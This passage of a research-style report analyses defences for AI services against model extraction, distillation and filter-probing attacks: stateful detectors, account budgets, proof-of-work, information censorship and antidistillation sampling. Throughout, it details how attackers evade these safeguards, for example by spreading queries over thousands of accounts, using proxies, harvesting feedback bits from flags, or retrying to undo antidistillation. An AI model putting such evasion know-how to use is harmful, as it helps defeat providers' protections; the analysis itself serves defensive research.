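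They begin with an idealized detector. It divides the range of each of an image's d numbers into bins of width 1, and flags a query only if all d numbers fall into the same bins as those of an earlier query. The attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of β to every number. Let f be the false-positive rate, which in this model is the chance that an honest image strays out of its own set of bins. Let s be the chance that a number in the middle of its bin is still there after the attacker adds noise. The argument then leads to

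detection rate ≤ f + (1 − f) · s^d

Hooda and colleagues give a weaker formula, which uses the chance that all d numbers leave their bins, although one is enough to avoid a match. Their formula is correct, but for an image with thousands of numbers it allows almost 100% detection at any realistic β. The table uses the stronger version, with a false-positive rate of 1% and the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

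| Attacker's noise (β) | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 of a bin | 99.8% |
| 0.125 of a bin | 82% |
| 0.15 of a bin | 8% |

A slightly bolder attacker can therefore escape this detector almost entirely. Tolerating more false positives hardly helps, since raising f from 1% to 10% increases the last figure only from 8% to 16%. But the model makes the problem look worse than it is, because it requires all the numbers to match. Blacklight needs only about half of its sampled hashes to match, so it tolerates small changes much better.

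Hooda and colleagues' second theorem covers a more general detector, which flags two images if their fingerprints are close together. The theorem assumes that the distance between fingerprints roughly follows the distance between the images. A service that wants few false positives can't set the matching distance too high, so it will miss an attacker's queries that are too far from earlier ones. The bound falls as the attacker's noise grows and rises with the average distance between ordinary images.

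This theorem limits detection only if the attacker's noise moves an image about as far as two unrelated images are from each other. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images. For attacks like those, the bound on detection is close to 100%, so the theorem allows excellent detection but doesn't guarantee any.

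The experiments are better evidence that the trade-off matters in practice. Hooda and colleagues measured false positives for Blacklight and a similar system, PIHA, on sets of up to a million images. They also measured detection rates with noise of several sizes. For both systems, a higher detection rate always came with more false positives. Larger noise made the trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both systems did badly once the noise exceeded 0.01.

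Spreading queries further apart also makes the attack less effective, as Qin and colleagues found with larger steps. In Hooda and colleagues' experiments, when the attacker used larger noise to estimate slopes, the resulting steps moved the classifier less towards a mistake, whatever false-positive rate the defender had chosen.

Hooda and colleagues also offer a proof of this effect, but it fails. Their theorem implies that an estimate from ten queries with noise of 0.01 almost always recovers the full size of the slope, but by their own definitions the estimate would typically be about 3% of that size. The only evidence for a slowdown is therefore experimental, and the experiments don't show how many extra queries a well-adapted attacker would need.

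The theory in both papers concerns attackers who search near one image. Stateful detection has also worked against some attempts to copy a model, when the attacker made each new query by altering an earlier one. Hooda and colleagues mention a system called SEAT that forced such an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts. But an attacker can copy a logistic regression with random, unrelated queries, which leaves no near-duplicates to detect.

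### From pictures to conversations

Li and colleagues left language to future work, although their fingerprinting method came from software that detects copied text, such as plagiarized source code and spam. A service can use it to find messages that share long passages, but honest customers of language models also send near-duplicates all the time.

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to classify complaints. Each request contains the same 2,000 words of instructions, followed by a different complaint of about 100 words. If the service computed fingerprints as Blacklight does, but from runs of words instead of pixels, any two requests would share about 45 of their 50 hashes, and the service would flag almost everything the company sent. The service could ignore passages that a customer repeats often. But an attacker could also put the changing part of an attack inside a long fixed prompt, and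 the service would then have to judge only the short part that changes.

Paraphrases cause the opposite error, because two wordings of one request may share no run of several words, and then their fingerprints would not match. A model that compares meanings could recognise paraphrases, but it would also group honest questions on popular subjects, such as those from thousands of students with the same homework. As with fixed noise, the service has to decide which texts count as the same.

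Comparing conversations across accounts makes this harder still, because ten similar requests in an hour may be suspicious from one account but are ordinary across millions. The service must also keep a record derived from everyone's conversations, including those of customers who chose it because it promised to delete them. Hashing the record with a secret value reduces the exposure, but anyone who has that value can still check whether someone sent a particular text they suspect.

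Safeguard flags may be a better signal than wording. The company with the complaints sends thousands of similar requests but probably triggers few flags, whereas the search in the AI Security Institute's 2026 report triggered many. A service could look for accounts whose requests are both similar and often flagged, or for several accounts with flagged requests on the same topic. Neither check would catch someone who splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, because the parts are neither similar nor likely to be flagged.

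### One attacker among 10,000 users

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose one of a service's 10,000 users is an attacker, and the detector flags 99% of attackers and 1% of honest users. It will probably flag the attacker, but also about 100 honest users. A flagged user therefore has only about a 1% chance of being the attacker.

| Honest users flagged | Honest users flagged per attacker | Chance that a flagged user is the attacker |
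|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change these figures, because almost all the flagged users come from the honest majority. If an employee needs ten minutes to review each account, the 1% detector requires about 17 hours of review per attacker. That may be worthwhile for catching an attacker who is after something very dangerous, but not one who only wants to get spam through a filter.

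These rates are per user, whereas Blacklight's are per query. If an honest customer submits 1,000 images and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets flagged. Rejecting that image is a small inconvenience, but closing accounts after one flag would punish most customers who use the service heavily. Li and colleagues therefore chose to reject individual queries, which also meant they did not have to find all of an attacker's accounts.

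The false-positive rate may also rise as the service grows, because each query has more stored fingerprints to match by accident. If 0.1% of honest users' images match at least one of 10,000 stored fingerprints, and each comparison is equally likely to produce an accidental match, nearly 10% would match at least one of a million. A busy service would need to require closer matches or delete fingerprints sooner, and either change would make attacks easier to hide.

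Waiting for several flags before acting would protect customers who are only rarely flagged by mistake. It would do little for those whose work produces similar queries, such as a shop that submits security camera frames or a photographer who takes ten pictures of the same scene. The detector would flag them repeatedly, just as it flags an attacker.

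## Do per-user budgets work when one attacker can hold many accounts?

A rule that closes an account after several flags is a per-user budget on flags. A company can also set a budget on queries, such as 1,000 requests a day, or on leakage, by estimating how much each reply reveals and refusing further requests when the total reaches a limit. A query budget is easy to run, but it counts an honest request the same as an attacker's. A flag budget doesn't affect users who never trigger the safeguard. A leakage budget would be the fairest if anyone could measure leakage accurately.

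### Closing an account at the third flag

Suppose a filter returns only flagged or not flagged, and closes an account at its third flag or after 1,000 queries. There is one possible transcript with no flags, 1,000 with one flag, 499,500 with two, and 166,167,000 with three. That makes about 167 million possible transcripts, or 27.3 bits. Without the flag limit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ transcripts, or 1,000 bits.

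If an attacker's blind attempt would work one time in 2⁴⁰, the 2^B bound then limits the chance that one final attempt succeeds to about one in 6,600. A stricter rule gives more protection but closes more honest users' accounts. The table assumes that the filter wrongly flags each request from an honest user independently, with probability 0.1%.

| Account closes at | Most feedback from 1,000 queries | Honest users who lose their accounts within 1,000 queries |
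|---|---|---|
| First flag | 10.0 bits | 63% |
| Third flag | 27.3 bits | 8% |
| Fifth flag | 42.9 bits | 0.4% |
| Tenth flag | 77.8 bits | under 0.001% |

By the fifth flag, the feedback exceeds 40 bits and the bound no longer rules out success, although a real attacker would probably need much more feedback than that. The company must also decide whether old flags expire. If the count restarts every month, a patient attacker gets another 27.3 bits each month. An honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a month would still have a 63% chance of losing the account within a year under the three-flag rule.

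The calculation fails if unflagged queries get informative answers. If each reply gives a score to four decimal places, 1,000 replies can carry 13,300 bits without triggering a flag. Someone copying a model or assembling restricted knowledge from permitted answers wants those answers and may never trigger the safeguard.

New accounts also break it. Two accounts can receive 54.6 bits between them, which is already more than the 40 in the example.

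### Charging for leakage

Differential privacy already has a method for running a leakage budget. The ordinary composition theorems assume that the privacy loss of every answer is fixed in advance, but in a live service, each query's loss is known only when the query arrives. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers et al., 2016) introduced two tools for this case. An odometer tracks the total loss so far, and a filter stops the answers when the total would exceed a set limit. If the limit is ε = 1 and a user has received 90 answers with a loss of 0.01 each, the total is 0.9. The filter would allow another answer with a loss of 0.05 but not one with a loss of 0.15.

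This guarantee still holds when users choose each question based on earlier answers. *DDUO* (2021) explains that choosing questions this way doesn't change the bound when the service simply adds up the privacy losses. With advanced composition, it makes the bound slightly worse.

The harder problem is to decide what a reply costs. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, estimated the cost for image classifiers and, instead of refusing queries at a limit, charged for them in computing time. Their system works as follows:

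1. The company trains a panel of 50 or 250 models on separate parts of its data. When a query arrives, each model votes for a label.
2. The system calculates a privacy cost from the votes. The cost is low if the panel agrees, because no single training record could then have mattered much.
3. It adds the cost to the user's total and compares this with the expected total for an honest user who has sent the same number of queries.
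4. It sends the user a puzzle, which takes exponentially longer to solve as the gap between the two totals grows.
5. The user's computer solves the puzzle and the service releases the exact label.

How much of the budget a query uses depends on how easily random noise in the vote counts could change the winning label. With 250 models voting and noise with a standard deviation of 10 added to each count, the winner has about a 0.02% chance of changing when the vote is 150 to 100 and a 24% chance when it is 130 to 120.

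The puzzle is to find an ending for a string of text that makes the hash of the whole string begin with a certain number of zero bits. A computer can only try endings until one works. For k zeros this takes 2^k attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The service can check the solution with one hash.

The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10, where the original classifier was 95.6% accurate.

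| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Slowdown | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 1.2 times | Not applicable |
| Attacker with similar images (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 1.2 times | 91.7% |
| Attacker with unrelated images (Knockoff) | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 86,185 seconds | 174 times | 87.8% |
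| Attacker with synthetic images (DataFree) | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9 times | 87.2% |

The puzzles barely slowed the most successful attack, MixMatch. It sends ordinary images of the kind the classifier was built for, then trains a copy on the returned labels and an equal number of unlabelled images. Because its queries look like an honest customer's, it gets puzzles of the same difficulty. On a collection of photographed house numbers, the copy was 97.2% accurate, compared with 96.2% for the original, and the puzzles made the attack only 3% slower.

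The puzzles work better against attackers who lack suitable images, but 86,185 seconds is still only about a day on one computer. Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and chose queries expected to trigger easier puzzles. These attackers needed less computation, but their copies were usually less accurate.

The estimated privacy loss is useful mainly for ranking users. The service doesn't add the noise that the calculation assumes, so honest users get exact labels, but there is no differential privacy guarantee. On a dataset of handwritten digits, an honest user who made 10,000 queries accumulated an estimated loss of 2,576. As a value of ε, that would allow a change to one record to multiply an output's probability by up to e^2576, which is effectively no protection. The calculation also estimates leakage about the training data rather than about the model,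 which is what the attacker wants.

An attacker with many accounts could probably avoid most of the delay. In a version of the CIFAR-10 test with 9,000 queries, the total privacy loss from the attacker's unrelated images was 4,437 higher than from an honest user's images. Spread over 100 accounts, the excess is only 44 per account, and the formula then gives puzzles that take little more than a second. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle for each query separately in such cases, whatever the account's history, but they did not test this. It may not separate attackers from honest users well. The average privacy loss per query was 3.3 for the attacker and 2.8 for the honest user, so puzzles hard enough to deter the attacker would also delay honest users with unusual images.

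### 16 million exchanges with Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distil its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

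The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. Other accounts belonged to commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

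The table shows what different caps would have meant, if each applied to an account's total use during the campaigns.

| Cap per account | Accounts needed for 16 million exchanges | When someone who sends 25 messages a day reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,600 | After 400 days |
| 670 | About 24,000 | After 27 days |
| 100 | 160,000 | After 4 days |
| 42 | About 381,000 | On the second day |

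A cap of 670 queries per account would have stopped some of the busiest accounts, but the attackers could have stayed under it by spreading their queries more evenly across accounts. The same cap would also have stopped a company that wanted to classify 1,000 complaints. A cap of 100 would have forced the attackers to use nearly seven times as many accounts, but many ordinary chat users would have reached it within a week.

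An attacker may also need far fewer than 16 million answers. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes that a dataset for supervised training usually has around a million prompts. Split across 24,000 accounts, that is about 42 prompts each. Smaller projects can fit within one customer's allowance. The Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Chinese model.

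A cap on queries may not restrict the resource the attacker is short of. Libon and colleagues distinguish an attacker's query budget, the number of calls to the model, from a data budget, the number of distinct prompts available. Good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers, and Lambert thinks getting them is often the hardest part. An attacker with few good prompts might use spare queries to submit each one several times and keep the best answer. Under a cap, the attacker could drop these repeats first and still collect one answer to every prompt.

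A flag budget would have had little effect if it relied on a safeguard that looked for dangerous requests. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as any customer might. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also noticed shared payment methods and synchronized traffic. A company can find these clues only by comparing accounts, and a separate budget for each account does not do that.

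### Who copied whom, and did it matter?

In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distillation: the three that Anthropic had named in February, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their joint advisory alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, spread their requests across several providers so that none would see the whole campaign, and used software that automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

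The agencies do not publish the underlying evidence, and some of the dates are hard to reconcile. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. R1 and V3 had both come out by early 2025, though DeepSeek later released updated versions.

China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the US used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had already accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, CNA reported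 in July (*Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). In private talks that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters. The accused companies had not responded by late July, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*).

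Outsiders have trouble checking who was behind a campaign. Anthropic attributed its three cases with "high confidence", using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a separate effort, begun in July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had made a similar complaint about American claims that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation.

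How tight a budget would need to be also depends on how much distillation helps, which is disputed. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation is a useful way to start training a model to reason, but doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese developers very much.

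In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax might have collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, which is enough to improve a model noticeably. One of Olmo 3's training datasets, by comparison, has 20 billion. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace those. Lambert also thought that Claude Fable 5 had probably come out too late to influence Kimi K3, whereas the agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's data.

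If Lambert is right about the volumes, a company does not need to stop every copied answer, because reducing a campaign from 13 million exchanges to 150,000 would remove most of its value. But an attacker looking for one input that defeats a filter may need only a few bits from one overlooked account.

### The price of another account

A per-user budget raises an attacker's cost per exchange by the price of an account divided by the number of exchanges the budget allows. If an account costs $5 and the budget allows 670 exchanges, each exchange costs about three-quarters of a cent more, and 24,000 accounts cost $120,000. If an identity check raises the price of a usable account to $100, the same 24,000 accounts cost $2.4 million. That price would probably deter a spammer, but might not deter a company trying to catch up with the best AI models.

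Identity checks burden honest users too. A five-minute check would take a million customers about 83,000 hours in total. Some people have no acceptable document, and others have good reasons not to connect their name to what they ask a chatbot. The company also has to store sensitive records that someone might steal. Even then, it learns who opened the account but not necessarily who uses it. A proxy service can pass a check and then resell access to people the company hasn't identified.

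Anthropic has so far described a narrower measure, in which it strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Programs that offer generous terms to a trusted group attract people who want to pass as members.

The same problem would affect tiered access, in which a company gives new accounts a small allowance and trusted customers a larger one. Suppose unverified accounts get 50 queries a day and verified accounts get 5,000, so that honest newcomers can try the service and heavy users can keep working. A network of 20,000 unverified accounts could still send a million queries a day, enough to complete the 16 million exchanges in 16 days. The company could also show the lower tier less, such as labels without scores, but that would make each query less useful to everyone in that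 tier.

Linking accounts goes further because it lets the company apply one budget to a whole network. The three agencies recommend watching for accounts that use their maximum allowance as soon as they open, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. (They also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers.)

How well linking works depends on what the attacker wants. If a company links and closes 99% of a network of 24,000 accounts, the other 240, at 670 exchanges each, can collect about 160,000 answers, close to the number Lambert considered negligible in DeepSeek's case. But under the three-flag rule, those 240 accounts can also receive over 6,500 bits from flags alone, more than 160 times the 40 bits in the earlier example. Linking could therefore ruin a large copying campaign and still leave an attacker plenty of feedback for finding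 one input that gets past a filter.

An attacker can also divide the work among companies, each of which sees only its own part. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. At 670 queries per account, that would take only about 150 accounts, and some of the same people might also be using Claude and GPT. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, as the agencies recommend. Сизов, citing Bloomberg, mentions cooperation between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

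Mistakes do more harm when companies share reports of suspected distillers. If one company wrongly identifies a customer as a distiller and three others act on the report, the customer loses access to four services instead of one and may not know where to appeal. Competitors also learn about each other's customers. A company could share only hashed payment details or network addresses, but even those can link an innocent person to an attacker who used the same office network or payment card.

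Lambert doubts that any of these measures can fully stop distillation spread across many accounts. A company could withdraw its API and offer its best models only inside its own products, but he thinks no leading developer will do this soon because the API is too important to its business.

### When users share a budget

Linking accounts creates a new problem for honest users because one person can use up everyone's allowance. A filter of the kind Rogers and colleagues describe tracks only the total, not whose queries contributed to it. If 200 students share a university's allowance of 1,000 queries a day, one student's script can use all of them overnight.

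Flag budgets are worse for shared accounts because three flags use up the whole budget. If 200 students share an account, one of them could get it closed for everyone, by accident or on purpose. A company that treats everyone at one network address as the same user would let any library visitor lock out the other readers there.

Giving each student a fixed share of five queries prevents this, but five may be too few for anyone with real work, and the shares of students who are away go to waste. The university could let students borrow unused shares, up to a limit. A student trying to disrupt the others could then use up the spare queries, but not the minimum reserved for each of them.

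A guarantee against every group of colluding users would require a single budget shared by all customers. This is practical for a census bureau that decides in advance which tables to publish, but hardly for a live service. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests, a total allowance of three flags would last 3,000 requests on average. With 10,000 customers, the service would have to shut down before most of them had made a request.

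### Work that no budget counts

A budget counts only the queries that reach the company's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it as often as their hardware allows, without an account that a company could limit or close.

The best of these models are not far behind closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic on industry benchmarks, according to Сизов. The real gap may be wider, since Lambert warned in February that benchmark scores make Chinese models look slightly stronger than they are. The gap also varies by subject. In a later article on distillation, Lambert describes American developers as far ahead on a physics benchmark.

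A closed service's budget can't stop someone from assembling restricted knowledge that an open-weight model already has. The budget can protect only what the closed model knows and open models don't, and only until open models catch up. If distillation helps them catch up, as Anthropic believes, copying one company's model also reduces how long every other company's budgets stay useful.

Open-weight models can also replace closed ones as teachers. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that a smaller one sometimes works surprisingly well. Open-weight models may be easier to distil because developers can modify them freely. Someone who can get most of their training data from open-weight models needs the closed service only for skills where it is clearly ahead, which might take thousands of queries instead of millions.

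An attacker who wants to defeat a particular company's filter still has to test that filter, but can practise elsewhere first. In the earlier example, the attacker had practised on a similar public model, and four bits of feedback could be enough for an even chance of success, while a single account that closes at its first flag can supply ten bits.

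## What is left for honest users who want what the attacker wants?

A pharmacist who asks a chatbot how much of a drug is dangerous needs the same number as a poisoner. A student who asks for a worked solution to a maths problem needs the same text as a company training a copy of the model. Rounding and noise work best when the attacker needs detail that honest users can do without, such as the small score differences that a contestant can ignore, but there is no such detail in these cases.

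### A limit on harmful information

For knowledge, the most direct theory comes from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They start with a harmful question and the answers to it that the company wants nobody to learn. An attacker gives a harmful answer some probability before talking to the model and another probability afterwards. The leak, in bits, is

p(after) × log₂(p(after)/p(before))

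If an attacker's belief in the harmful answer rises from 25% to 90%, the leak is 1.66 bits. This is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two beliefs, multiplied by the final belief so that small suspicions don't count too much. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% leaks 0.03 bits and a rise from 10% to 90% leaks 2.9 bits, though the two would count the same without the multiplication.

This measure excludes what the attacker learns about harmless answers. An attacker who becomes convinced of something false and harmless has gained information in the ordinary sense, but the company has no reason to mind.

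A service satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if the expected leak over k exchanges is at most ε bits. This must hold whatever the attacker asks and for every set of prior beliefs the company has decided to guard against.

No company can check every combination of 100 questions, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem. If no single exchange leaks more than ε bits, then k exchanges leak at most

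kε + a dependence term

The dependence term measures how much the replies reveal about one another to someone who already knows the answer to the harmful question. If the replies are fixed once that answer is fixed, or vary independently, the term is zero and the separate leaks simply add up.

This assumption can easily fail when an attacker pieces together restricted knowledge from harmless parts. Suppose the secret is a single digit. One reply gives a random number from 0 to 9, and another gives the last digit of the sum of that number and the secret. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal all 3.3 bits of it, so the entire leak is in the dependence term. Facts that are dangerous only in combination behave in much the same way.

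The theorem can also fail slightly when the replies are independent, because the measure counts a fall in the attacker's belief as a negative leak. Suppose an attacker is 70% sure of a harmful answer, and each reply has a 50% chance of confirming that answer if it is right and no chance if it is wrong. One reply leaks 0.048 bits on average, but two leak 0.108 bits, which is more than twice as much. With ordinary mutual information, independent replies together leak at most the sum of their individual leaks, so a cautious company could set its limit in those terms.

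### Returning one answer in fifty

To enforce the limit, Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism called randomised response, which they adapted from a method for protecting people who answer surveys. It works as follows:

1. The company works out the most that any single answer could leak.
2. It divides the leak it will allow per answer by this worst case. The result, capped at 1, is a probability t.
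3. For each question, the service returns the model's answer with probability t. Otherwise it returns something safe, such as a blank.

Suppose the worst case is 0.5 bits per answer, and the company will allow a total of 1 bit over 100 answers. That allows 0.01 bits per answer, so t is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. If blanks are worthless, honest users keep 2% of the service's value wherever the mechanism applies. They would keep 20% if the company allowed 1 bit over 10 answers, and 0.2% if it allowed 1 bit over 1,000. All of an attacker's accounts count towards the same total, so a company that expects attackers to hold many accounts has to use one of the lower percentages.

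The 2% figure comes from adding up 100 separate leaks, so it assumes the dependence term is zero. In the digit example, an attacker could ask for each of the two numbers 50 times. If the service makes a fresh random choice each time, there is a 40% chance that both numbers get through at least once. The expected leak is then 1.3 bits, which is more than the allowance, even though neither number leaks anything alone.

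The allowance is also only an average. An attacker who asks 100 questions has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer and a 5% chance of getting five or more, enough to leak 2.5 bits.

A blank also has to be uninformative, which it is if the service uses the same odds for every question. But then someone who asks for a pancake recipe also gets a blank 98% of the time. If the service uses the mechanism only for questions that a classifier labels sensitive, a blank reveals that the question was labeled sensitive, as a refusal does.

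### What an honest learner could still get

A cleverer mechanism might remove the harmful part of an answer and keep the rest. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a limit that covers every mechanism that keeps the leak per answer below ε. It concerns honest users who also want to learn something, and measures what they learn in bits:

honest user's gain ≤ ε + H + R

H is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the harmful question would still be about the honest user's question. R is how much the attacker learns about harmless answers from the reply. The limit applies to every harmful question and every attacker on the company's list, so the combination of question and attacker with the lowest total determines how much the user can learn.

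Suppose the pharmacist has 3 bits of uncertainty because any of eight doses is equally likely to be the dangerous one. If the poisoner has the same question and the company counts all eight answers as harmful, H and R are both zero, and the pharmacist can learn at most 0.01 bits from a reply. If the answer to the poisoner's question would settle only one of the pharmacist's three bits, H is 2, R is still zero, and the limit rises to 2.01 bits. There may be no mechanism that reaches this upper limit.

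The theorem makes the conflict clear, but a company would have trouble applying it because doing so requires knowing what attackers already believe. If a reply completely reveals a harmful answer, the amount leaked depends on what the attacker believed beforehand.

| Attacker's belief before asking | Leak from a full answer | Share of answers the service could return at 0.01 bits each |
|---|---|---|
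| 0.1% | 10 bits | 0.1% |
| 25% | 2 bits | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 6.6% |

The attacker who knows least therefore limits how much information everyone else gets. An expert who is already 90% sure may be much closer to causing harm, but the leak measures how far a belief moves, not how dangerous the last piece of information is.

The company also has to define which answers count as harmful. This is easy in a multiple-choice test, because one option is correct. For a request to write malware, the definition would have to cover every possible text that contains a working program, and nobody can list them all.

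Finally, the company has to know the worst-case leak over every question anyone could ask. Existing estimates of leakage from language models can easily be too low. If the true worst case is 2 bits instead of 0.5, a service that returns 2% of its answers could leak 4 bits over 100 exchanges instead of 1.

In an experiment on models from 2024, Glukhov and colleagues showed that permitted answers can together reveal knowledge that a service would refuse to give directly. They did not test randomised response on a real service.

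### Spoiling answers for a copier

Someone copying a model wants the same useful answers as an honest user, but uses them to train a student model instead of reading them. A defender may be able to exploit this difference. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's written reasoning bad training material while keeping its final answers mostly right.

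The company doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. The method then works as follows:

1. In advance, the company makes a second copy of the stand-in and adjusts its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at some task, such as mathematics.
2. Before the main model writes each token, the system compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. Training on a token that the worse copy favours would probably harm a student.
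3. The system makes those tokens more likely, by an amount that depends on a strength setting, λ.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

If the main model gives two tokens probabilities of 75% and 25%, and the adjustment triples the odds of the less likely one, each then has a 50% chance. A higher λ harms students more but also makes the main model choose worse tokens.

Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Raising the temperature left a student worse than it was before training only when it cut the teacher's own accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still got 70% right. Libon and colleagues put the teacher's accuracy without any defence at about 90%, so honest users would see about three times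 as many wrong answers, while the student lost about 40 percentage points.

The teacher's accuracy may also make the method look better than it is, because it counts only final answers. In one example from the 70% setting, the model began its answer to a question about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" several times and stating that its main role was "to provide XML-RPC requests". It reached the right total only later. This text would help a person learn to solve the problem about as little as it would help a student model.

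### If honest users can retry, so can an attacker

The original test assumed that the attacker asks each question once. Libon and colleagues dropped this assumption but kept the same teacher, stand-in and student. They fixed the data budget at 5,231 problems (70% of the training set) and varied the query budget from one to four times that number. They focused on five values of λ at which the teacher was still right at least 70% of the time.

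Cleaning up the collected text, which requires no queries, alone raised the students above their untrained accuracy at all five settings. When the attacker could also retry problems the teacher got wrong, twice as many queries as problems (about 10,500) almost restored the students' normal accuracy at the three weakest settings.

When the interface also let the attacker write the start of each reply, the students' accuracy rose by about another five percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, students almost fully recovered at all five settings. The same defence could lower a student's accuracy by 40 points or by only a few, depending on the number of queries and whether the attacker had this option.

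A defender therefore has to decide how many queries to expect from an attacker. Libon and colleagues suggest a matched-utility budget, based on the harm the defence does to honest users. If the defence spoils some answers, honest users will ask again until they get a good one. The defender has to allow those retries, so it should assume that an attacker makes as many. The attacker's query budget is then the number of problems multiplied by the average number of attempts an honest user needs per problem.

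If every answer has a 70% chance of being right, an honest user needs an average of 1.43 attempts per problem, so the budget for 5,231 problems is about 7,500 queries. At the same overall accuracy, the budget is larger if some problems are harder than others. For example, if the model always solves half the problems and has a 40% chance of solving each of the rest on any attempt, its overall accuracy is still 70%, but the average rises to 1.75 attempts and the budget to about 9,200 queries.

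With matched-utility budgets, students came close to full recovery even at the stronger settings. A stronger defence spoils more answers, so these budgets allow the attacker more retries. Libon and colleagues interpolated these results from the budgets they had tested. They also counted only the problems that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, over 90% of the total, so the true budgets would be larger.

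Honest users and attackers do not always benefit equally from retries, because retrying selectively requires knowing which answers are wrong. A programmer can check code by running it, but someone who asks for the solution to an unfamiliar problem may believe a wrong answer. The simulated attacker retried the problems that the teacher had got wrong, which requires an answer key or some other check. An attacker with a key could therefore gain more from retries than many honest users do, while one without a key might recover less than the experiment suggests.

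The same argument applies to randomised response. If each attempt has a 2% chance of returning a real answer, the company has to allow about 5,000 attempts for an honest user to get 100 real answers. An attacker with 5,000 attempts also gets about 100 real answers, which could leak 50 bits instead of the intended 1. Allowing only 100 attempts preserves the 1-bit limit, but leaves the honest user with about two real answers.

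### An attacker who favours the best answers

An attacker can also recover much of the loss without making any more queries. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) models copying as a game between a teacher and a student. The teacher may change its answers, but only within a limit that keeps them useful. The student may give some of the released answers more weight in training. For a given measure of an answer's value to the student, the student's best response is to favour the most valuable answers, and the teacher's is to make those answers less likely.

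Allouah and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling and a cheaper defence of their own, called Product-of-Experts. The table shows their results on GSM8K.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student that weights all answers equally | Student that favours valuable answers | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 times |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 times |
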